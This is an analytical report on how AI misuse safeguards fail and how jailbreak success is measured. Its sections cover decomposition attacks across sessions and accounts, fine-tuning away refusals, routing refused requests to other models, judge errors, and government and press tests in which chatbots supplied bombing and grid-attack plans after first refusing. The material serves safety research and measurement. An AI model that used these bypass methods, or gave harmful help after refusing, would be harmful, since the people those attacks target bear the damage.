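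*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a different failure. Many poorly aligned reasoning models recognized a harmful prompt and leaned toward refusing throughout their thinking, but that tendency dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Retraining on the 1.7% of the safety data with the steepest drops fixed this about as well as retraining on all of it. The two papers differ somewhat on when the decision is made, and Ri and colleagues' main tests used fairly small models, so neither establishes how the largest commercial models behave. But both show that a model can discuss the danger sensibly without that discussion determining what it does.

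### A purpose that only the user can vouch for

Even a better-trained model wouldn't know who is typing, so its safeguards often depend on the identity and purpose the user states. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, describes attackers who gave Claude invented personas and presented the steps of a break-in as routine technical work. A good reason for a request also makes helping seem more appropriate, which intensifies the conflict between the model's goals.

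Sometimes the user states no purpose at all, real or false. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned, describes an app studio that ran thousands of fake dating profiles on Claude. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

One countermeasure is to give less weight to the user's stated reason and more to what the answer would let somebody do, as OpenAI's safe completions are meant to do. This makes lying less useful, but it doesn't help when a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher need the same answer. Anthropic concedes that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm. The company concludes that the only safe way to offer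 the most advanced biological capabilities is verified access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

These checks are much harder to fool than a typed claim, but criminals can steal a verified user's credentials. In spring 2026 a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Verifying who a user is also doesn't establish what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat program, which developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Many of them could have passed a background check by answering honestly.

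### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The form of a request affects whether safeguards catch it. In a case Anthropic labels GTG-30006, an Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. But the actor also split the projects into ordinary-looking web-development tasks across later, smaller sessions, where the safeguards worked less consistently. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown, but it was large enough for the actor to develop a working set of surveillance tools with Claude's help.

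One reason safeguards fail is that a model can miss the danger in a request when the harmful aim isn't stated outright. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared harmful aims stated outright with the same aims when a model had to infer them from scattered parts. Across 15 models, the average rate of safe responses was 95% to 100% for stated aims and about 40% to 60% for inferred ones. The models could accurately reconstruct harmless aims divided in the same way, so comprehension was not the main obstacle. This looks like the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described, with models having learned to refuse dangerous requests when they are stated but not when they have to be inferred.

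Models varied widely, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of the technology. GPT-5.2 responded safely to 67–92% of the inferred aims, depending on the conditions, and Gemini 3 Flash to 2–33%. More reasoning effort also helped, which contrasts somewhat with Ri and colleagues' results, perhaps because here the model had something to work out. But it took more computing and didn't close the gap.

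Safe responses became less common when the parts were surrounded by more text. With the simplest kind of inference, the average rate of safe responses fell from 60% with no surrounding text to 45% with 64,000 tokens of it. A long conversation can hide a project in the same way, and it gives the user repeated chances to get past a refusal. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused a request from a user linked to China's security services, then complied after further prompting. A detector that retains information from one message to the next, such as the probe that Alfano and colleagues designed for Beam, addresses this directly, but only within a session.

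The pieces of a harmful project may never appear in the same session. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the work became more divided. But dividing the work made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the listed components of the incendiary weapon in any condition. Success required only half the components, a threshold that Isak and Dressman call a convention.

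The countermeasure is to keep a record of what a user has already obtained. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a chatbot to get remote jobs under false identities. Drafting a cover letter or answering an interview question is harmless on its own, so the provider could recognize the scheme only by reasoning across many separate conversations.

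Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, does this with a checklist. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the chatbot's answers and marks which components they supplied. The system adds these to the user's running inventory:

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

Each v is a string of zeros and ones for one session, with a 1 for every component supplied. The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component stays in the inventory V once any session has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components some attack needs. Harmless sessions add nothing, so an attacker can't dilute the record with small talk. In tests, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that reviewed each session separately caught 44.6%.

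Wrongly flagging ordinary users may still be a problem. The published scores imply that about 95% of Magnet's flags were correct. If attackers made up half of the test set, the detector would have wrongly flagged three or four harmless users in a hundred. If one real user in a thousand were planning an attack, only about one flag in fifty would be correct at the same error rates, and someone would have to review the rest. The checklist also misses any attack that the experts didn't think of.

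### One person, several accounts

Magnet assumes that each attacker uses a single account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company can do when an attacker uses several. Its main result is a proof that monitoring requests is not enough.

Three accounts might each ask for one part of a dangerous project. They could belong to one person who combines the answers offline, or to three strangers who each want one part for an ordinary reason. If the company can't link the accounts, its records are identical either way, so any rule based on those records must treat both cases alike. A better classifier or a probe can't distinguish them either, because anything the company computes from the requests will also be identical.

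Some defenses can still work. If most honest users who ask for such things have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, a new account is a clue. It stops working when honest users also have new accounts, or when attackers can try again after a block. For a rough estimate of the effect of retries, suppose a project needs four answers and the company is willing to block 1% of honest requests for each. An attacker whose requests look the same as honest ones gets all four on the first try with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. With one independent retry for each, the probability rises above 99.9%.

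Sun and colleagues got similar results when they tested ten policies on 91 tasks and more than 11,000 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They capped false blocks at 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, and every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the caps. On types of task new to the defenses, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

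Information from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, would help, as would making new accounts harder or more expensive to open. Both measures reduce privacy and make the service harder for honest people to use. Companies could also control how people use the answers, though that is hard to imagine for a chatbot that only returns text.

The proof describes an attacker who leaves no trace, but real attackers are often careless. The Iranian actor in GTG-30006 spread its work over 16 single-person organizations, and Anthropic still connected them, though it can report only the cases it found. New identities also seem easy to get. People affiliated with Alibaba were using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

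### When the weights are public

Classifiers, probes and account reviews run on the developer's own servers, so once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without these safeguards. The developer may release a classifier as well, but the user decides whether to switch it on. The only safeguards built into the weights are refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge left by filtering the pre-training data.

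Further training can quickly undo refusal training. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, as would be expected if refusal training had mainly affected those tokens. Further training on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so some users may remove them by accident.

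Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such changes harder. Qi and colleagues designed a method that limits how far further training can shift the opening tokens, and it preserved refusals better. However, the limit is part of the further training procedure, so it works only if whoever does that training chooses to use it. A company can require it when customers adapt a model on its servers, but not once a stranger has the weights. The result is therefore not evidence that refusals in an open-weight model would survive a determined user.

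Filtering pre-training data has better evidence behind it. In the experiment cited in the *Singapore Consensus*, which tested further training directly, filtering made dangerous biology much harder for the model to learn. It makes sense that filtering would last longer, since the user has to teach the model something new rather than uncover what it already knows. But someone with the right documents and enough computing power can still overcome it with more training, and a state laboratory is much more likely to have both than a lone amateur.

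Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, and that the new model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying and published no figures for this claim. If the claim is right, filtering a model's training data by subject will protect less than one would hope, because general reasoning ability partly makes up for the missing material.

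All this matters more because the best open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed ones. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the gap at only several months.

### Refused by one model, answered by another

A user refused by one company's model can try another company's, which may be more permissive. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Its developers built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and they wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

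The refused request may also be the easy part of a project. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that a user can take the difficult but harmless steps to a leading model and the simple but harmful ones to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Together, the two produced malicious code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either did alone, and replacing either model with a better one improved the results. The leading model answered only questions it was supposed to answer, so a perfect refusal policy for that model would not have prevented the harm.

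Still, it matters which model people end up using. Another researcher in Anthropic's report spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on avian influenza, but the classifiers on the company's stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that they helped substantially less than a more capable model would have.

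## Measuring whether a safeguard has failed

When researchers call a chatbot easy or hard to jailbreak, they usually rely on an attack success rate. This is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which a bypass produced an answer that a judge classified as harmful. The judge can be a person or another model.

A jailbreak's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether testers count attempts or requests. Suppose a tester tries ten requests ten times each and gets one harmful answer to each of five requests. The success rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per request. Papers usually report the rate per request, though Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that many don't define it clearly.

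Two jailbreak success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same requests, the same number of tries, the same judge, and attackers with the same access and skill. Jailbreak research often compares rates that were measured under different conditions, which is like calling a new drug better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one.

The requests used to test a safeguard can be a poor measure of whether it has failed. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 questions that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of them without any jailbreak. These rates overstate the models' failures because some of the questions were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities against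 OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions.

Access matters because an attacker who can run a model privately can tune an attack to it. Without that access, the attacker may have to develop the attack on a different model and hope it carries over. Xu and colleagues measured how well attacks carry over using Security Cube, their framework for evaluating attacks, defenses and judges. The attack that carried over best succeeded 43% of the time on new models, less than half its rate on the models it was developed on.

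### One try or a hundred

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and no try affects another. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100. For the same model, a tester who allows 100 tries will therefore report a success rate more than 40 times as high as a tester who allows only one.

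In results published by its developers, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a well-known rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but those figures can't show that it is.

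Asking a model the same question many times can produce much of the success that researchers credit to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put the 160 questions to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. In one configuration of the model, 83% of the questions got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, and the harmless questions inflated both figures, so the match is only approximate. Even so, researchers who report the best of 50 tries with a jailbreak should also report that result for the unmodified questions.

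Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result in October with 50 more plainly harmful requests. When they tried each request once on a small Llama 2 model, none of their three judges counted any answer as a success. After 100 tries with the same wording, the judge that examined content most closely found at least one success for half the requests, and one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. This fits the view that refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a hypothesis. A current commercial model, with classifiers around it, may behave quite differently.

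Real tries are seldom independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low, mainly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If the average success rate is 2% because every request has a 2% chance, 100 tries succeed on about 87% of requests. If it is 2% because two requests in a hundred always work and the rest never do, 100 tries succeed on 2%, the same as one try. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. The single-try rate stayed near 20% across most configurations, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries varied widely and was higher when more of the requests had at least a small chance of success.

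An attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal should also do better on the tenth try than on the first, so the formula will underestimate the overall success rate. A company that notices the refusals and restricts the account lowers the chance of success on later tries. These complications make it hard to infer the chance per try from a published rate. For example, the update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives a success rate of about one half within ten attempts. That would imply a 7% chance per try if all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent. For attackers who adapt, the chance probably starts lower and rises.

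The number of tries allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one based on a fictional scenario and one on repeated rewording. At first, the fictional scenario had one try per request and scored 32%, while the rewording had up to 25 tries and scored 64%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five tries, the fictional scenario rose to 66% and the rewording fell to 16%. This change also left the rewording attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of tries may not account for the whole reversal.

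### How judges err

The simplest automated judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It can't distinguish a useful answer from an empty one. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages, using 50 requests and three small open-weight models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under the phrase-matching judge, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% when a language model scored the content of the answers, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read a set of 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

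Researchers had recognized the problem of empty answers earlier. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, has a judge rate how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give its scoring rule:

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here s is specificity, c is how convincing the answer is, and r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does any answer with the lowest marks for both specificity and convincingness. An answer with 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The rule penalizes vagueness but doesn't measure correctness, so a model can score well by inventing a procedure that looks specific and plausible to a judge who lacks the expertise to check it.

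The judges were evidently responding to different features of the answers, because they ranked the two attacks in opposite orders. A trained classifier gave the fictional-scenario attack 0% and the translation attack 62.7%, while the judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions gave them 37.3% and 2.7%. Researchers therefore can't reconcile the scores just by adjusting for how strict each judge is.

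To find out which judges are right, someone has to label the answers by hand. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4o mini with 60 malicious questions, each in 11 jailbreak versions, and discarded answers that contained a stock refusal. They labeled 330 of the rest, counting an attack as successful only if the model understood the malicious intent and gave a complete, clear answer to the original question. About 22% passed, or 73 answers, a count inferred from the published scores. Treating every answer without a stock refusal as a success would therefore have overstated the success rate on this set more than fourfold.

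They then tested judges from earlier research, including the ones used in the benchmarks StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakRadar. Another judge relied on the safety classifier Llama Guard.

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of claimed successes that were real | Share of real successes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge based on Llama Guard | 77.9% | none | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |
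| HarmBench | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge here, because most of the attacks had failed and a judge could be 77.9% accurate by labeling every attack a failure. The scores imply that the Llama Guard judge did this. JailbreakRadar counted nearly any answer that sounded cooperative as a successful attack. StrongREJECT missed about three-quarters of the real successes, perhaps because its abstract criteria led to cautious judgments.

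JailMeter, the judge that Huang and colleagues built, first removes the clutter that a jailbreak adds to an answer, such as role-play or irrelevant code. One model splits the answer into pieces, and another picks out those that bear on the original question. Two more score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the process repeats until the combined score stops improving. A final model judges only what remains. That model was 87.9% accurate when given the whole answer, so removing the clutter accounts for much of the improvement. The comparison somewhat favors JailMeter because its developers wrote the definition of success and labeled the answers by it, while the other judges were built to different definitions.

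Llama Guard did much better in Xu and colleagues' comparison, where its success rates came within about 8 percentage points of the human figure. Huang and colleagues had removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest answers to classify, and that probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. The best judge Xu and colleagues tested, a group of models that assess an answer together, came within 0.34 points but used about 18 times as many tokens. A judge can match the human rate and still misclassify individual answers. If it wrongly accepts ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others, its overall rate will be correct despite twenty mistakes. Human labels are also imperfect. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the human annotators scored 0.84 and the two most consistent automated judges scored 0.80.

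An imperfect judge would do less damage to comparisons if it made the same mistakes everywhere. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. On average, the measured rate is:

A = tα + f(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If t is 90% and f is 30% on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second model seems considerably safer, although both are equally vulnerable. Something similar has happened in practice with Claude 2.1. Two kinds of judge often mistook its characteristic safe response for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

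Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and these mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one successful jailbreak in 100 answers, even for a model that never gives a harmful one. A tester who keeps only the highest-scoring of many answers is therefore partly selecting for the judge's mistakes.

### Whether a jailbroken model answers less well

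Even a complete answer may be wrong, and a jailbreak could make errors more likely. If a model has to interpret a disguised request or keep up a fiction, it may do worse at the task. This is hard to test with real weapons questions because someone would have to verify the instructions.

*The Jailbreak Tax*, a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues, studies jailbreaks using harmless questions. According to Huang and colleagues, Nikolić's team trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, then jailbroke the models and tested whether they answered correctly. The "tax" is the accuracy lost through the jailbreak. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not resemble real malicious requests, and solving a mathematics problem is different from troubleshooting a chemical synthesis. But the design separates whether the model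 agreed to help from whether its help was any good, while a success rate combines them.

Huang and colleagues' tests suggest two ways that the quality of answers can suffer. Some attacks rewrite or divide the request so heavily that the model answers a different question. When the researchers retested 11 published methods, several scored well below their original results, partly for this reason. Smaller models also tended to have trouble following complicated jailbreaks and to produce incoherent answers, so they looked safer than larger models because they were less capable.

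Expert attackers seem able to avoid most of the loss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its testers' universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give. The same appears to hold for longer tasks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, says jailbreaks the Institute found seemed to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability.

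These findings can both be true. The Institute's experts were looking for jailbreaks that kept answers accurate and could discard the rest, while academic tests usually include every attempt. So the average jailbreak may well degrade answers, but a capable attacker can look for one that doesn't. Neither kind of test determines whether an accurate answer enables anyone to do harm.

### What an average leaves out

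Even with a sound judge and equal tries, a success rate alone can leave out much about how an attack performs. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assessed attacks only by success rate. Security Cube adds other measures, such as how consistently an attack works, how well it transfers between models and how much it costs. The researchers used it to test 13 attacks on ten models and, separately, five defenses.

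One attack averaged about 58% across the ten models. But it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them and at most 5% on the other four, so the average describes its performance on none of them. Averaging over attacks is misleading too. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average success rate, 16.8%, yet the most effective attack on it succeeded 68.5% of the time. An attacker who knew which one worked would face a much weaker model than the average suggests. (All ten models are now well out of date.)

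The attacks also varied in consistency. The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of 12 questions and measured the spread of the results, on a scale where 0 means the same outcome every time and 0.5 is the most mixed. The attack with the highest average success rate, 66.6%, was also the least consistent, at 0.44. That inconsistency would matter to a user with only one attempt, but very little to someone who could keep trying. A low spread doesn't show that an attack works, since an attack that always fails also scores 0.

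The attacks differed most in how many tokens they used. On a small Llama 3 model, the attack that used the fewest needed about 900 tokens per request, and the one that used the most needed about 444,000, roughly five hundred times as many. Averaged over the ten models, their success rates were nearly the same, at 55% and 58%. On the Llama model, however, the low-token attack succeeded 57.5% of the time and the high-token attack 97%. A success rate alone doesn't show how many tokens an attack needs.

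### Hours of expert effort

An alternative is to measure directly how hard attackers have to work. The UK AI Security Institute has good reason to do this, because success rates were once of little use to it in comparing the safety of models. In tests it published in May 2024, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers tried the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

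The Institute now reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. When it compares systems, it counts only jailbreaks that also get answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly a fortyfold increase.

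In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the Institute's Xander Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones (Davies, 2025). In his examples, the time varied widely depending on what the testers attacked. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other harmful subjects about 10 minutes. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

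The 2026 figures concern hacking. In April the Institute reported that it had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. Penligent, citing the system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

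The 10-minute and 7-hour figures are for biology, while the 6-hour figure is for hacking, where a safeguard has to let through many more legitimate requests. Comparing all three therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse defended than its predecessors. The fortyfold increase between the first two is a fairer comparison because the subject was the same. But luck or timing accounts for a large part of it, since the testers had to find and apply an attack that was already public to break the first system, whereas they had to invent one for the second.

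How much an hour of effort achieves also depends on who is doing the work. Contestants spent thousands of hours on Anthropic's prototype classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, while the Institute has found one for every system it has tested. Part of that difference must come from the safeguards, since the prototype was too strict for commercial use. But the Institute's team has spent two years on this work with most of the leading companies, and an hour of its time is probably worth many hours of an amateur's. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Davies added that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenses improve. If so, the same safeguard would take less time to break now than it would have two years ago, and the figures may understate how much safeguards have improved.

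The hours also measure only the work of finding a jailbreak. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, another person can use it in minutes, at least until the company blocks it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks depend less on skilled labor and more on computing power and the number of queries a company will tolerate before it acts, which a count of expert hours doesn't measure.

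The figures do support the conclusion that deliberate work on safeguards can make an attack much harder. The long times for biological misuse reflect the classifiers and testing that companies have devoted to that subject. General improvements in the model don't seem to have the same effect. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

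Companies also still report success rates, which can be hard to compare with the hours. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if both models faced the same attacks, but the figure depends on OpenAI's choice of tests and doesn't include the classifiers around the model. It also doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each try had the same independent 8.5% chance of getting past a refusal, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

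## Government and press tests of public chatbots

University researchers often attack a bare model, sometimes an old one whose weights they can download, so that they can run thousands of attempts under fixed conditions. An investigator or journalist who opens an ordinary account tests the whole product, including the model, any classifiers around it, and any action the company takes against suspicious accounts. These tests are more realistic, but they tend to be small, and testers can't publish enough detail for outsiders to check the results without revealing the method.

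### Four chatbots, one attempt each

The covert US test began when Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. The investigators picked the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

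All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators got around the refusals with common techniques, which GAO has not disclosed, and had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a specific location, and both bombing plans included an exact date and time.

To find out whether the plans would work, the investigators did their own research and surveillance and interviewed experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. They also worked with experts to determine which parts they could safely validate. This implies that they left some parts untried, so their finding that the plans were viable rests partly on expert judgment.

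Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which drew on reporting by MS NOW, described safeguards beyond refusal. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after its chatbot had supplied the information. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake. A late lockout still stops follow-up questions. A real attacker would also have to gather materials, which gives the police some time if the company tells them. Hassan wants to require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

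Four plans from four chatbots sounds conclusive, but four attempts are very few. Suppose an attempt of this kind succeeds with probability p on any of the chatbots. The probability that all four succeed is then:

P = p⁴

If each attempt had a 47% chance of success, four successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with safeguards that usually withstand a determined investigator for half a day, but it is compatible with a success rate of either 60% or 100%.

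The test also does not rank the chatbots. GAO identified them only by letter, and even with the names, one attempt each on two different scenarios would be too little to compare them. GAO's 12 hours cannot be compared with the UK AI Security Institute's times for finding a universal jailbreak, because GAO's figure is an upper limit on the time needed to produce one complete plan. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

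### What the companies objected to

The companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their chatbots, but complained that the test had no control group, so it couldn't show whether someone with a search engine would have found the same material. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but argues that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The hours come from the test, while the weeks or months are an estimate, because nobody did the same job without a chatbot. The companies are right that this comparison is missing, so the test can't establish how much the plans would help an attacker. It does show that the safeguards failed, because the investigators got answers to requests the chatbots had refused.

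SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, noted that the investigators had used a paid American account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. A free or foreign account might therefore have given different answers. The point is less convincing as a defense, because a subscription costs little compared with an attack, and someone planning to bomb an American city may well live in the United States.

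All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The agency gave them its findings on request, so they had a chance to fix the weaknesses it had found. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, still told reporters that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to our nation", but a single round of tests can't establish whether the risk is growing.

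### Instructions that specialists tried out

In the same spring, the BBC used publicly available techniques to get bomb-making instructions from versions of Grok and Gemini. Licensed specialists then built a device from the instructions and detonated it at a controlled site. Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, said the instructions were credible for making a viable device, as bdnews24 reported in *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026).

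This is a much stricter check than reading the answer, because an explosion shows that one set of instructions worked. It doesn't show whether an amateur could have used them, since a specialist may correct an error or fill a gap without noticing, and knows how to avoid injury. The demonstration also gives no success rate, because a chatbot that produced one sound answer and many useless ones could have passed.

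The BBC's follow-up may be more informative than the explosion. Faisal (2026) reports in *BBC Investigation* that when the broadcaster repeated its techniques four months later, most of the models it tried refused. Then in October, FAR.AI got past the safeguards again with similar public techniques, and many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini, gave its researchers detailed information.

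The most natural explanation is that the companies had blocked the known techniques without removing the underlying weakness. But the October testers were specialists and used slightly different techniques from the BBC, so some of the difference could be due to skill. The safeguards may have become harder to beat between April and October, but still beatable.

Google replied that the model the BBC had tested earlier is no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreaking methods. If so, part of the improvement the BBC saw in the summer may have come from replacing the model rather than fixing it. The reply is less relevant to the October results, which came from later tests. Nobody responded on behalf of Grok.

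FAR.AI reported many universal jailbreaks for xAI's and Google's flagship models in its own July audit. Its October results fit that pattern but don't independently confirm it, since the same organization did both. The BBC's April work, done by a different team, also fits the pattern.

### From one success to a rate

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI by gradually steering conversations toward biological weapons. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to The Next Web, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88% depending on the model.

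The range is more useful than an average. If each conversation were an independent attempt, an attacker would need about 12 conversations on average to succeed with the most resistant model (1/0.08) and just over one with the least resistant (1/0.88). Five turns take a few minutes, so a dozen conversations would take an evening, unless the company suspended the account first. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. That is plausible, but a test limited to five turns measures how quickly an attacker can succeed more than whether a persistent one eventually would.

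A success in Cisco's test also means less than one in the BBC's. "Information about biological weapons" can be anything from the history of a treaty to a laboratory protocol, and the rates mean little without knowing which answers Cisco counted as successes. A strict tester might count an answer that the chatbot's developer meant to allow.

In a larger test, Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases of terrorist use. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. When the researchers presented the same requests as research, the figure rose to 42%.

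The study's figure of about a third refers to requests, although DW introduced the study as suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help. The figure would be the same if nine of the 27 models had answered every request and the rest none, or if every model had answered about a third. A would-be attacker could switch chatbots in the first case, and rephrase the question or ask a different one in the second.

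The research framing may have raised the rate by more than ten percentage points. If the 32% is an average over both versions of the questions, the plain version must have scored lower. With equal numbers of each, it would have scored 22%, and a single claim about the user's purpose, which is about the simplest bypass there is, would have nearly doubled the rate. A counter-terrorism official could see the increase as a safety failure, while a historian of terrorism could see it as a modest improvement, because honest researchers want models to be more forthcoming with them.

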